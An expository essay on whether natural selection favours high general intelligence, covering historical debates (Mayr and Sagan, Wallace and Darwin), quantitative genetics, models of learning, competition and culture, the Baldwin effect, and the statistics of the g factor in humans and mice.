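# Does natural selection favour high general intelligence?

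## What it means for selection to favour intelligence

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits spread through a population because their bearers leave more offspring. General intelligence is the ability to solve many different kinds of problem, including new ones. In nearly four billion years of life, only one surviving lineage has reached the human level, and it did so very late. The human level means the range of cognitive ability in present-day humans, including language and cumulative culture (knowledge that people pass on and improve over generations, beyond what any one of them could invent). It is this rare even though general intelligence seems like an obvious thing for selection to spread, since an animal that can work out where food will be next month, or what a rival is about to do, ought to have an edge almost anywhere.

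The biologist Ernst Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan drew opposite lessons from this in *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1996), an exchange about the search for radio signals from other civilisations. Sagan held that, other things being equal, "it is better to be smart than to be stupid", and he saw an overall trend towards intelligence in the fossil record. Mayr replied that eyes evolved independently scores of times but high intelligence only once, among perhaps 50 billion species, and that bacteria, fungi, plants and nearly all animals get along without it. The two explanations he could think of were that selection does not favour high intelligence at all, or that high intelligence is extraordinarily hard to acquire.

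The 50 billion is a guess. Lineweaver (2007) sides with Mayr in *Paleontological Tests* but estimates that about 100 million species have ever lived. One success is a tiny fraction of either figure. Sagan's better objection was to counting species rather than planets. The only planet known to be inhabited has produced a technological species, with time to spare, and if one planet is too small a sample to generalise from, Mayr's ratio is worthless too. Sagan also suggested that a slightly more capable species may eliminate its competitors. In that case, an observer living soon after the first success would find exactly one, however many other lineages might otherwise have followed.

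The dates below come from Mayr and Lineweaver, though geneticists now usually put the human-chimpanzee split somewhat earlier than Mayr's 5 million years.

| Years ago | Event |
|---|---|
| 600–700 million | First animals with heads; simple nerve nets are probably older |
| 310 million | Last common ancestor of birds and humans, with a small brain |
| Over 200 million | First mammals |
| 85 million | Last common ancestor of dolphins and humans, also small-brained |
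| 20 million | Dolphins and their relatives already have large brains for their bodies |
| 5–7 million | Human and chimpanzee lineages separate |
| Under 3 million | Rapid brain growth begins in the human lineage |
| 300,000 | *Homo sapiens* |

Life existed for some three billion years before nervous systems evolved. The growth that separates human brains from ape brains happened in the last 0.5 per cent of the time since heads appeared.

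### Three questions in one

"Does selection favour intelligence?" can mean at least three things. The first is whether more intelligent individuals in a particular population leave more offspring than their neighbours. The second is whether evolution, given time, tends to produce human-level intelligence. The third is whether selection would keep raising intelligence once a species had reached that level. An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others, though people often argue as if it did.

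Selection could favour a particular mental ability without producing general intelligence. A bird that hides food in autumn and lives on it through the winter should survive more often if it remembers its hiding places better. Selection could favour that memory for a million years without improving the bird's other mental abilities. Dolphins evolved large brains, presumably because large brains helped them survive and reproduce, but Lineweaver observes that they have not built a radio telescope in the 20 million years since. An animal that lives under water and has no hands may have little use for the intelligence needed to build one.

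Conversely, evolution might reach human-level intelligence somewhere even if extra intelligence is useless to nearly every species, because there are so many lineages and only one has to get there. Sagan argued similarly that each route to intelligence may be unlikely even though their combined probability is substantial.

High intelligence rarely evolves, but that does not show how selection acts on it once it has. Charles Darwin did not believe in any inborn tendency towards mental progress. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he nevertheless expected the abler members of each class in civilised nations to rear more children, which would raise average ability, though he allowed that other causes might more than cancel the effect. Miles, in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024), argues that selection must stop at the human level. In his view, once shared ideas replace kinship in holding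 groups together, behaviour no longer expresses natural selection, and nothing remains to push intelligence higher. That inference looks wrong as it stands, because whatever holds groups together, selection acts on ability as long as people differ genetically in it and the difference affects how many children they raise.

### How fast selection can work

Estimating how much selection it would take to change a species requires three terms. Fitness is an organism's expected contribution of offspring to later generations. Its actual contribution also depends on chance, since lightning can kill a very fit animal before it breeds. Heritability, written h², is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from the kind of genetic differences parents reliably pass on to their young. It ranges from 0 to 1 and describes one population in one environment. Directional selection pushes a trait's average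 steadily up or down.

The breeder's equation connects these:

R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is the parents' average trait value, weighted by each parent's number of offspring, minus the average for their whole generation. R, the response, is the change in the average from that generation to the next.

Suppose the heritability of some measure of intelligence is 0.5, and the parents are 0.02 standard deviations above their generation's average, which is 0.3 points on an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15. Then R = 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, so the average rises by a hundredth of a standard deviation per generation and takes 100 generations to rise by a full standard deviation. Selection of that strength arises if each additional standard deviation of intelligence brings 2 per cent more offspring, which nobody living in the population would notice.

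A hundred human generations is 2,500 to 3,000 years. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 10,000 generations, so the same pressure, kept up throughout, would have raised the average by about 100 standard deviations, which did not happen. The equation strictly predicts one generation at a time, and long selection can use up genetic variation faster than mutation replaces it, so no biologist would seriously extrapolate that far. Still, the calculation shows that weak selection has had ample time to produce very large changes, so a long period without change needs explaining. Where intelligence has not changed for millions of years, S or h² must have stayed near zero, or selection must have repeatedly reversed direction.

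Selection may fail to raise average intelligence for several reasons. Stabilising selection keeps a trait near an intermediate optimum. For example, without modern medicine, very small and very large human babies die more often than those of intermediate weight. A population already at its optimum has a selection differential (S) of about zero, so its average stays the same however strongly selection acts against the extremes. The optimum often reflects a trade-off, in which improving one trait worsens another. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so an animal that grows more of it must eat more or put less energy into something else, such as muscle or young. Selection can also change a trait indirectly, because it is genetically tied to another trait under selection, and this can lower intelligence as easily as raise it. Finally, the link between ability and number of offspring may not be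 genetic. If well-fed animals both learn faster and breed more, S is positive, but their young inherit none of the advantage, so the breeder's equation overstates the response to selection.

Field biologists have tried to measure the link between cognition and fitness directly. In *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?*, Madden, Ellis and colleagues (2025) collected 45 studies of 26 species in which researchers gave individual animals a cognitive task and later recorded their survival or breeding, or some proxy for these. Of the 211 relationships between performance and fitness in these studies, 149 were not statistically significant, 48 linked better performance to higher fitness, and 14 linked it to lower fitness. Larger samples were less likely to yield a significant result, which suggests that small studies are published mainly when their results are significant. Most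 of the significant relationships held only under certain conditions, such as in one sex.

This is weak evidence that smarter animals generally do better, and even weaker evidence that they don't. If lifetime offspring number has a standard deviation about as large as its mean, then 2 per cent more offspring per standard deviation of intelligence amounts to a correlation of about 0.02. Detecting that reliably would take roughly 20,000 animals. The review also included no measure of lifetime reproduction. Selection fast enough to transform a species within a thousand generations could have gone undetected in those 149 null results.

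### Brain size as a stand-in

Much of the evidence about the evolution of intelligence is evidence about brain size. Researchers can't test the reasoning of extinct animals, and few tests are fair to species as different as fish and monkeys. But skulls survive, and the space inside a mammal's or bird's skull gives a good estimate of its brain volume.

Absolute size won't do. SciPer's summary of a *Review of Contributions to the Theory of Natural Selection* records a Victorian critic's objection that elephants and whales have larger brains than Cuvier or Napoleon. Big bodies come with big brains, so researchers usually work with relative brain size: brain size compared with what one would expect for an animal of that body size. The palaeoneurologist Harry Jerison turned this into a number, the encephalisation quotient. For mammals, with weights in grams, a common version is

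EQ = brain weight ÷ (0.12 × body weight^⅔)

A person weighing 65 kilograms has an expected brain weight of about 194 grams. The actual weight is about 1,350 grams, which gives an EQ of about 7, compared with 1 by definition for the average living mammal. Some researchers prefer an exponent of ¾ rather than ⅔ for body weight, and the choice changes the scores of very large and very small animals, sometimes enough to change their ranking.

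The quotient still measures brain tissue, which can be a poor guide to behaviour. A crow's brain weighs a few grams, yet *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) reports tool use in crows, as well as in mammals other than primates. It cites such evidence as grounds for doubting that human intelligence was a "hard step", an event too improbable to expect within a planet's habitable life. A larger brain might also mean better hearing or finer control of the limbs rather than greater intelligence. Psychologists use g for the statistical factor shared by different cognitive tests among individuals of one species, and G for the corresponding factor in comparisons between species. How closely brain size follows either is a separate empirical question.

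Lineweaver points out that humans chose relative brain size as the yardstick because they rank highest in it. If a species holds the record for any trait, that trait will appear to rise when traced through the species' ancestors. He illustrates this with an invented "nasalisation quotient", by which 200 million years of evolution appear to lead up to the elephant's trunk. Most lineages that branched off from the human one kept about the same relative brain size, just as most animals' noses stayed the same length.

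Lineweaver concedes three exceptions on Jerison's chart. Relative brain size also rose in birds, in dolphins, and in the group of hoofed mammals and carnivores, after each had split from the human line. He discounts these because all of them inherited a head, a small brain and the same genes for adjusting it, so he attributes their convergence more to this shared inheritance than to any universal pressure. This is a fair warning against predicting what happens on other planets. It is much weaker support for the claim that selection seldom favours large brains on Earth, where every vertebrate already has this inheritance and three groups separately evolved relatively larger brains.

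### Wallace's doubt and Darwin's answer

Alfred Russel Wallace and Darwin announced the theory of natural selection jointly in 1858. Eleven years later Wallace decided that it could not account for the human mind. Darwin heard that an article was coming, and in a letter of 27 March 1869 he hoped Wallace had "not murdered too completely your own & my child".

Wallace argued in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870) that selection can only make a creature good enough to survive against its competitors, and cannot build an organ before it is useful. Setting the average brain size of the great apes at 10, he put that of the peoples he called savages at 26 and that of Europeans at 32. The few prehistoric skulls then known were about as large as modern ones. Yet he guessed that the gap in mathematical attainment between a European mathematician and a man who could count only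 to five was more than a thousand to one. He concluded that the second man's brain could do far more than he used it for. Wallace thought this man's daily life took little more thought than a wolf's or a fox's, so a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's would have been enough. Since selection could not have produced the surplus, he inferred that a higher intelligence had guided human development, much as a breeder guides that of cattle.

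Wallace's claim about daily life is the weak point of his argument, because it rested on a Victorian ranking of races and not on any measurement of what living by hunting and gathering demands. The rest of the argument holds up better than its conclusion. Wallace was right that people without mathematics have brains capable of it, and this is even more puzzling given that *Homo sapiens* existed for almost 300,000 years before anyone wrote down a proof.

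Darwin wrote to Wallace on 14 April 1869 that he differed "grievously" from him and saw no need for an additional cause. Wallace replied on 18 April that his opinions had changed "solely" because of certain remarkable phenomena he had tested for himself, by which he meant those of spiritualism. Darwin remained unconvinced. In 1870 he reread an earlier article of Wallace's on human evolution and, in another letter, challenged Wallace to refute his own doctrine.

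Darwin publicly disputed the claim that simple societies need little intelligence. In the second edition of *The Descent of Man* (1874), he argued that humans in the rudest state are the most dominant animals that have ever lived. He attributed this partly to their bodies and social habits, but also to weapons, traps, rafts, fire and above all language. These inventions, which an ape with a slightly better brain would not have had, come directly from observation, memory, curiosity, imagination and reason.

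That refutes the idea that the large brain went unused, but it does not fully explain why a brain good enough for making traps and fire could also do geometry. To explain this, Darwin borrowed a suggestion from the American philosopher Chauncey Wright that even slight proficiency in language might take more brain power than the greatest proficiency at anything else. If so, a species that could talk at all would have brain power left over for other things. Wright offered this as a conjecture, and neither man could test it.

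Darwin thought that selection did not always improve minds, and wrote in the 1871 edition that "progress is no invariable rule". He thought that humans and other animals had always varied enough in their mental powers for selection to improve those powers steadily, but that improvement also required many favourable circumstances at once and a severe struggle for existence. In terms of the breeder's equation, which came decades later, he thought the limit was the selection differential (S) rather than heritability (h²).

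## Mathematical models of when intelligence pays

If intelligence has stayed the same in most lineages for millions of years, the simplest explanation is that most animals are already at their optimum. In a small model, selection raises intelligence only up to this optimum, where the harm to fitness from a further increase equals the benefit.

Let x be an animal's intelligence on an arbitrary scale, and suppose that intelligence adds 10(1 − e^(−x)) to its fitness and subtracts 2x. The numbers are invented, but the shapes of the two functions are plausible. The benefit rises steeply at first and then levels off towards 10, because a little intelligence is enough to solve the most common problems and more of it helps only with rarer ones. Each unit of intelligence reduces fitness by the same amount.

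The benefit curve has a slope of 10e^(−x) and the cost line has a slope of 2. The slopes are equal at x = ln 5, about 1.6, where the animal gains 8, loses 3.2 and comes out 4.8 ahead. An animal with x = 3 solves more problems and gains 9.5, but it loses 6, so it comes out only 3.5 ahead and leaves fewer offspring than an animal with x = ln 5.

Halving the cost raises the optimum by about 0.7, to ln 10, or about 2.3. Each further halving adds the same amount, so doubling the original optimum would require cutting the cost to a fifth. If the cost of the first unit exceeds its benefit, the optimum is zero, as is presumably the case for oak trees.

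Long life favours intelligence mainly by spreading the cost of building and training a brain over more years. An animal that lives twice as long has twice as many occasions to use its intelligence, so the benefit becomes 20(1 − e^(−x)). If the whole cost falls in youth, while the brain grows, it stays at 2x and the optimum rises from 1.6 to 2.3 (ln 10). But brains also burn energy every day. If the whole cost is upkeep, it doubles along with the benefit and the optimum doesn't move. If half of the original cost is growth and half is upkeep, doubling the lifespan raises the optimum only to 1.9, and even an endless life would not raise it past 2.3.

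Experiments are needed to determine the real disadvantages of learning. In *Nematode mind*, Zwoinska, Paida and colleagues (2025) list slower development, lower fertility and shorter life among those that researchers have linked to it.

### Learning versus instinct

If the best behaviour never changes, an animal doesn't need intelligence to get it right. Selection can make the behaviour innate, which spares the animal the mistakes it would make while learning. In 1991 the biologist David Stephens worked out when learning does better than inherited behaviour. *On the Evolution of Learning* (Bergman and Feldman, 1994) summarises his conclusion that learning helps with events that change between generations but are regular within one.

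A two-state version makes the condition exact. Suppose that an animal can eat red berries or blue ones, and that only one kind is nourishing in any generation. Red is the good kind in a fraction f of generations, where f is at least a half. An animal has a fitness of 1, plus 1 more if it eats the right kind. One that eats red by instinct has an average fitness of 1 + f. A learner samples both kinds and settles on the right one with probability r, at a cost of k, so its fitness is 1 + r − k. Learning wins when

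r − k > f

With r = 0.9, k = 0.1 and f = 0.6, the learner scores 1.8 and the instinctive animal 1.6. If red is right in 95 per cent of generations, the instinctive animal scores 1.95 and wins. It also wins if the berries change so often within a lifetime that early experience is a poor guide to later meals. If r falls to 0.6 while f stays at 0.6, the learner scores 1.5 and the instinctive animal 1.6. In *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009) tested the effects of the reliability of experience (r) and the fixity of the best action (f) on fruit flies over 30 generations. The interaction between the two determined whether learning evolved.

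Averages understate the advantage of learning when a whole population faces the same conditions at once. At f = 0.8 the two strategies tie on average, at 1.8 each. But a lineage grows by multiplication, so a bad generation lowers its long-run growth more than an equally good one raises it. The instinctive lineage doubles in four generations out of five and stays the same size in the fifth, so its long-run growth is a factor of 1.74 per generation. The learners grow by a factor of 1.8 every generation and eventually replace it.

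This formula assumes that the animal can learn. *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* (Kozielska and Weissing, 2024) also simulates the learning mechanism. Each of its 1,000 foragers inherited a network of ten artificial neurons that predicted the quality of food from a cue, such as its colour. A forager could spend the first part of its life learning, by comparing its predictions with the food's real quality and adjusting four connections in its network. It spent the rest of its life eating, so it had one fewer meal for each lesson.

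The returns to learning diminished, much as in the optimum model, and foragers usually gathered the most energy with an intermediate amount of learning. When the best food changed greatly every generation, foragers that did not learn chose no better than at random. When the number of lessons could evolve and the food changed every generation, that number settled at about 17 in a life of 500 time steps. When the change was small and came once in 100 generations, learning disappeared because selection on the inherited network could keep up without it.

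Environmental change determined whether learning evolved, but where it did, the amount of learning hardly depended on how often or how far the environment changed. This counts against the idea that unstable climates kept selecting for higher intelligence, although the foragers in the model had only one thing to learn, whereas real animals have many.

In Kozielska and Weissing's simulation of foragers, cutting the lifespan from 500 steps to 50 made learning less likely to evolve. The short-lived foragers that still learned took fewer lessons, but these filled a larger share of their lives. Kozielska and Weissing knew of only two earlier models of lifespan, which gave conflicting results on whether long or short lives favour more investment in learning. In their own simulation, the answer depends on whether one measures investment by the number of lessons or by the share of life they fill.

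Learning brought no benefit in a population of random networks, so it could vanish before the networks evolved to use it. To prevent this, the modellers imposed 20 lessons on every forager for the first 10,000 generations. Nothing in nature does this, so a species could remain without learning even where a population of learners would do better.

Pontes, Mobley and colleagues (2020), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning*, started with programs that could only copy themselves and let them evolve in a virtual world where they reproduced faster if their parents had followed a trail of nutrients well. The nutrients carried cues about where to turn, and some of these cues varied between generations but stayed the same for a lifetime, as Stephens's condition requires. Learning still evolved only rarely, which shows that an environment can reward learning without producing it. Many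 lineages found flexible ways of following the trail that worked so well that learning had little to add. Where learning did appear, it was built from reflexes that had evolved earlier to exploit the stable features of the world.

### Specialists and generalists

Learning can be as specialised as a food-hiding bird's memory. In nature, rats get ill from bad food rather than from lights, and they readily connect a stomach upset with something they tasted but not with a light or a sound. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* uses this example to show how selection tunes learning to particular kinds of information.

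Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argued that selection should build minds largely out of specialised mechanisms like this one, partly because they are efficient. A mechanism made for one problem can have the relevant facts built in, so it works fast and needs little experience. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, add that general processes may need disproportionate amounts of brain tissue, which uses a lot of energy, and may be less reliable at producing behaviour that raises fitness. Selection can also add or change a self-contained mechanism without disturbing the others, although Burkart and colleagues note that some researchers question whether modular minds evolve more easily.

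The other part is harder to answer. A complex adaptation needs many genetic changes, and each spreads only if it helps in the same way over many generations. A new problem has not come up before, so it is unclear how selection could build a device for solving new problems. Cosmides and Tooby themselves suggested that what looks like general intelligence emerges from many specialised mechanisms working together.

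The psychologists Dan Chiappe and Kevin MacDonald took the opposite view in 2005 and called general intelligence an adaptation to novelty and unpredictability. They loosened the definition of an adaptation to include it, arguing that a mechanism need not match any recurring feature of the environment as long as it produces useful results often enough over evolutionary time. Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, objects that "often enough" reintroduces recurrence.

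He is right that something has to recur, but this weakens Chiappe and MacDonald's argument less than he thinks, because the device's usefulness can be what recurs. The vertebrate immune system is a good comparison. It shuffles gene segments to make an enormous variety of antibodies, then multiplies the cells whose antibodies happen to bind an invader. It can defeat a virus that none of the animal's ancestors met. Selection could build it because every generation met some new infection, even though no particular infection had to return.

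Koenigshofer argues that new problems are new only in their details. He borrows an example from the psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa, in which lightning sets fire to a tree near a camp and the fire spreads to dry brush. Kanazawa counted this as a problem that could never recur, because lightning never strikes the same place twice. Koenigshofer replies that by this reasoning every falling apple would be a new event. The place is new, but fire still burns what lies in its path, water still puts it out, and this fire resembles earlier ones. He writes each problem as a sum, E = I + n, where n stands for the details that never recur and I for the relations that always do, namely cause and effect, events that go together, and similarity. Over many generations, selection can act consistently on I but not on n. On this view, general intelligence is a set of mechanisms specialised for relations that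 appear in nearly every problem.

The psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler argument in Scientific American's *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?* He argues that any regularity can exert selection if it poses a challenge, and that "complex situations that defeat instinct" count as a regularity, however much they differ from one another. Growing social groups and cultures would have made such situations more common for human ancestors.

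Together, these replies refute the claim that selection could not build general intelligence, but they don't explain why it so seldom builds much of it. Causes and similarities are as common in a mouse's life as in a human's, so if their presence were enough for high intelligence to evolve, mice would have it too. The explanation must lie in the disadvantages of intelligence and in how much an animal can still gain from it once instincts have dealt with its usual problems.

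People sometimes cite the no-free-lunch theorems as mathematical proof that general intelligence is impossible. David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known version in 1997. It concerns searching for the best of a finite set of options by trying them one at a time. All search methods that never repeat an option perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning values to the options.

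Suppose four trees stand in a row, each with or without fruit, giving 16 possible arrangements. A monkey finds fruit in the first tree and must choose between trying the second and the fourth next. Of the eight arrangements with fruit in the first tree, four have fruit in the second and four have fruit in the fourth, so if all arrangements are equally likely, the choice makes no difference. A cleverer search rule would do no better. In a real forest, however, neighbouring trees share soil and sunlight and often fruit together, so a monkey that tries the nearest tree tends to eat sooner.

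The theorem therefore rules out a mind that outperforms others on average across all logically possible worlds, most of which are patternless noise. Specialists do no better than generalists by that measure either, and the theorem does not show that they do better in the actual world, where the same few regularities keep recurring. It does imply that any successful general intelligence must rely on assumptions that happen to be true of its surroundings, and Koenigshofer's causes and similarities are good candidates. The theorem sets no limit on how intelligent an animal could become, since a better grasp of real regularities remains an advantage wherever they hold.

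### Arms races

In the models so far, intelligence helps an animal deal with an environment that does not respond to its behaviour. When animals compete, the value of intelligence also depends on how intelligent the others are. *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition* criticises an early analysis by the biologist Harley for missing this by treating the other learners as a fixed, averaged background.

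The optimum model can include rivals with one extra term. Let each unit of intelligence above the population's average bring an additional s, through stolen food, better alliances or won fights. Fitness is now

10(1 − e^(−x)) + s(x − average x) − 2x

An individual gains by increasing x until 10e^(−x) + s = 2. But everyone else is under the same pressure, so the average rises too and the extra term shrinks back to zero.

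| Value of out-thinking rivals (s) | Intelligence at which the population settles | Net gain to each animal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 1.9 | 4.6 | 0.7 |
| 2 or more | No limit | Falls without limit |

Competition makes these animals more intelligent but worse off. When s reaches 2, the advantage over rivals is enough by itself to offset the drawbacks of each extra unit of intelligence, so there is no longer an optimum. Competition can therefore push intelligence far beyond the level that finding food or avoiding predators would favour. This makes it an attractive explanation for the human brain, and researchers have included social competition in models fitted to the growth of hominin brains.

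In practice the race must eventually stop. The model assumes that the hundredth unit reduces fitness no more than the first, but an animal that already uses much of its food to fuel its brain will lose more fitness from the next increase. Once the loss per unit rises above s, the population settles at a new optimum.

Competition does not always reward the better learner either. In the hawk–dove game, two animals contest a resource. If the resource is worth 4 and losing a fight subtracts 10, two hawks fight and average −3 each, two doves average 2 each, and a hawk takes all 4 from a dove. An animal that can learn will learn to give way to an opponent that always fights, since 0 is better than −3. The opponent then gets 4 every time because the other animal can learn. Always fighting works only while it is fairly rare, because animals that do it fare badly against each other, but the example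 shows that s can be negative.

### Copying and culture

Rogers (1988), in *Does biology constrain culture*, showed that learning from others may not raise a population's fitness at all, even though it seems an obvious advantage of intelligence because many animals can use one animal's discovery.

*Model 18*, an online tutorial, simulates a version in which every animal has a baseline fitness of 1 and gains 1 more for behaving correctly. Individual learners work out what to do for themselves. They succeed half the time and lose 0.2 to the effort, so their average fitness is 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. Copiers avoid that loss by imitating a random member of the previous generation. In one generation out of ten, the environment changes and everything the previous generation knew becomes wrong.

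The first copiers almost always copy individual learners, who are right half the time, and the information is still valid nine times out of ten. The copiers are therefore right 45 per cent of the time and have a fitness of 1.45, so copying spreads. As it does, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, whose information may be many generations old, and they are right less often. Copying stops spreading when copiers' fitness has dropped to 1.3, at which point they make up about five-sixths of the population.

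The average fitness is then 1.3, the same as before copying appeared, even though selection favoured copying at every step. Laland (2004) compares the two types to producers and scroungers, because individual learners give up some fitness to produce information that copiers then use.

The paradox depends on each animal using only one method. *Critical Social Learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) extended Rogers's model. In the tutorial's version, animals copy first and learn individually only if the copied behaviour fails. With the same figures as before, a population of these critical learners behaves correctly 91 per cent of the time and has an average fitness of about 1.87. They lose fitness to individual learning only when copying fails, and the next generation can copy each success.

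This solution assumes that an animal can tell whether a copied behaviour works without losing any fitness in the process. That is reasonable for cracking a nut, which either opens or doesn't, but much less reasonable for avoiding a slow poison. Copying also raises average fitness if the environment never changes, but then instinct would eventually work as well. More generally, copying benefits a population when it reduces the fitness lost through individual learning or makes that learning more accurate, but not when it only lets some animals avoid learning for themselves.

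Culture can raise or lower the optimal level of intelligence. Suppose that animals can copy the answers to half of their problems without using intelligence. Their own intelligence then brings a benefit of only 5(1 − e^(−x)) and a loss of 2x, so the optimum falls from 1.6 to 0.9. If animals instead need intelligence to absorb what others know, and this doubles the benefit of intelligence, the optimum rises to 2.3. More intelligent animals will also discover more, which leaves more for the next generation to absorb and raises the optimum again.

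This second feedback needs cumulative culture, which a mixture of copiers and lone learners is not enough to produce. According to Mullon and Lehmann (2017), individuals must learn from others first and then by themselves, so that they add to what is already known. This order of learning is necessary but not sufficient. The feedback is also hard to start, because the first animal intelligent enough to benefit from a large stock of knowledge is born into a population without one. It must support its brain but gains little from it. That could help explain why human-level intelligence is rare, even if selection strongly favours it once cumulative culture is under way.

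### The Baldwin effect

Learning can also affect how genes evolve, even though animals do not inherit what their parents learned. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin suggested that this could happen because animals that learn a useful behaviour survive, and selection can then favour descendants that need to learn less of it. In 1987 the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan demonstrated this effect with a very simple simulation.

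Their organisms had 20 switches in their brains. One setting of all 20 was highly useful and every other setting was worthless, including those with 19 switches right. If genes fixed every switch, only one of the 2^20 possible organisms, or about a million, would be good. A random population of 1,000 would produce it about once in a thousand generations. Even then it would probably be lost, since mating would mix its genes with those of a partner that had many switches wrong.

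Hinton and Nowlan allowed a third kind of gene, which left its switch undecided. At the start, a quarter of the genes were right, a quarter were wrong and half were undecided. Each organism made up to 1,000 guesses in its lifetime, setting its undecided switches at random each time, and stopped if it found the good combination. Its chance of becoming a parent was proportional to 1 + 19n/1000, where n was the number of guesses it had left. That value was 20 for an organism born with all 20 switches right, 10.5 for one that succeeded halfway through its life, and 1 for one that never succeeded.

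An organism with even one wrong gene could not succeed, and only about three in 1,000 started without one (0.75^20 is 0.3 per cent). An organism with no wrong genes and ten undecided switches faced 1,024 combinations and had a 62 per cent chance of finding the right one. Most organisms without wrong genes had more undecided switches and worse odds, but the first success would still come within two or three generations on average, instead of a thousand. Successful organisms left many more offspring, and those with fewer undecided switches succeeded sooner, so the wrong genes soon disappeared and the right ones spread. Because of learning, selection could favour organisms that had only some of the right genes, and fitness could rise gradually instead of in a single jump.

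The undecided genes were still common after 50 generations, though. An organism with five of them has 32 combinations to try and needs about 32 guesses, so it scores roughly 19.4 out of a possible 20. That 3 per cent difference in fitness is much smaller than the earlier ones, and chance can easily outweigh it in a population of 1,000. Learning can therefore slow evolution as well as speed it up. It helps selection find a distant solution, but then reduces the effect of most remaining genetic differences on fitness, because poorly equipped animals can learn what they lack.

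The Baldwin effect can work for or against general intelligence. It makes the ability to learn more valuable, because a population of learners can reach adaptations that others would almost never find. But the good setting in this simulation never changed, and in such a world selection slowly replaces learning with instinct. Genes that leave the setting to learning keep their advantage only if the good setting changes between generations, which is also Stephens's condition.

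## Test scores and whether intelligence is one quantity

The models so far gave each animal a single number, x, for its intelligence. Real animals have many abilities, such as memory, self-control and a sense of direction, and selection can raise general intelligence only if these abilities vary together. If they vary independently, selection can only improve them one at a time, as with the food-hiding bird's memory.

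In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others, and also tended to be better at telling musical pitches apart. He proposed that a single factor, g, was responsible. Psychologists have since found the same pattern, known as the positive manifold, in nearly every set of mental tests given to people.

### Extracting a factor

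Researchers first rescale the scores so that each test has a variance of 1, which gives ten tests a total variance of 10. They then find the weighted sum of the ten scores that varies most between individuals, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first principal component, and its variance divided by 10 is the share of the total variance it "explains".

Suppose that ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.3. The best weights are then equal, and the variance of the weighted sum is

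1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7

which is 37 per cent of the total. The other nine components have 7 per cent each. If the tests did not correlate at all, every component would have 10 per cent.

In humans, the first component of test scores, g, typically accounts for about 40 per cent of the variance, according to Burkart and colleagues. A share that large requires only a weak correlation between tests, of about 0.3. At that correlation, someone who does better than another person on one test will also do better on a second only about 60 per cent of the time. Using fewer tests also makes g look bigger. With the same correlations, the first component would account for 44 per cent of the variance in five tests and 31 per cent in a hundred.

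### What might lie behind g

A factor summarises correlations without explaining them. Spearman thought that all mental tests draw on a common cause, which he compared to energy. Later psychologists suggested that this cause is the speed or efficiency of neurons. If they are right, a mutation that makes every neuron work better will improve every ability, and selection for any one of those abilities can spread the mutation.

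Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that g can arise without a common cause. Suppose the mind consists of 1,000 small independent elements and each test uses a random 300 of them. Two tests will share about 90 elements, so their scores will correlate at 90/300, or 0.3. Ten such tests give the same 37 per cent as before, although this mind has no general element. Selection would have to improve hundreds of elements separately to make a person with such a mind better at everything.

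In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation, mutualism, in which abilities start out independent but help one another develop. For example, a good memory helps a child learn words, and the words then help the child reason. If so, selection could strengthen g by lengthening childhood, without directly improving any ability. Burkart and colleagues note that larger brains take longer to mature, which would give abilities more time to help one another develop.

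Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway (2016) proposed process overlap theory, in which most tests need the same few processes, such as attention and working memory, as well as processes of their own. The shared processes are a bottleneck, so improving them helps on nearly every test until another process becomes the bottleneck. Working memory correlates closely with g (0.72 on average in Burkart and colleagues' review), which fits this theory well but would also fit a common cause. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) points out that under the sampling, mutualism and process overlap theories, g is a statistic but not a thing in the head.

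The choice between these theories hardly matters over a single generation, because the response to selection depends on how strongly the genetic influences on different abilities correlate, not on why they correlate. In the earlier example, heritability is 0.5 and the parents are 0.02 standard deviations above average. If selection acts only on memory, memory improves by 0.01 standard deviations. If reasoning is equally heritable and its genetic correlation with memory is 0.3, it improves by 0.003. If the two abilities correlate only because well-fed children do better at both, reasoning does not improve.

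g also leaves out everything that individuals have in common. Sauce and Matzel (2013), in *The causes of variation in learning and behavior*, illustrate this with scurvy. All humans carry a defective gene for making vitamin C, and without that defect nobody would get scurvy. But because everyone has it, it does nothing to explain why some people get scurvy and others don't. In the same way, a population of clones with identical upbringings would have no g, however intelligent each of them was.

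The general factor in test scores, g, does not refute Cosmides and Tooby's picture of a mind made of specialised mechanisms. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues, 2009) argues that if individuals differ in some low-level property of their neurons, a general factor will appear even when the mechanisms built from those neurons do different jobs.

### Test batteries for animals

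The best evidence for g outside humans comes from mice. Matzel's group gave 56 genetically varied mice five learning tasks, including telling odours apart, finding their way and learning to avoid a place where something unpleasant had happened. Performance correlated positively across all five, and one factor explained 38 per cent of the variance. *A Dopaminergic Gene Cluster in the Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Performance* reports 41 to 42 per cent in two further groups of 30 mice. With only five tasks, though, an average correlation of 0.22 between tasks would produce 38 per cent.

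The factor also predicted performance on other kinds of task. In one, mice had to search efficiently through a branching maze they had already learned, and their efficiency correlated at 0.60 with their general learning score. In another, mice learned which toy animals went together, so that when shown one they could find food under its partner. The experimenters then showed them an unfamiliar toy. A mouse that reasoned by elimination would look for food under the only other unfamiliar toy. Success at choosing that toy correlated at 0.44 with general learning.

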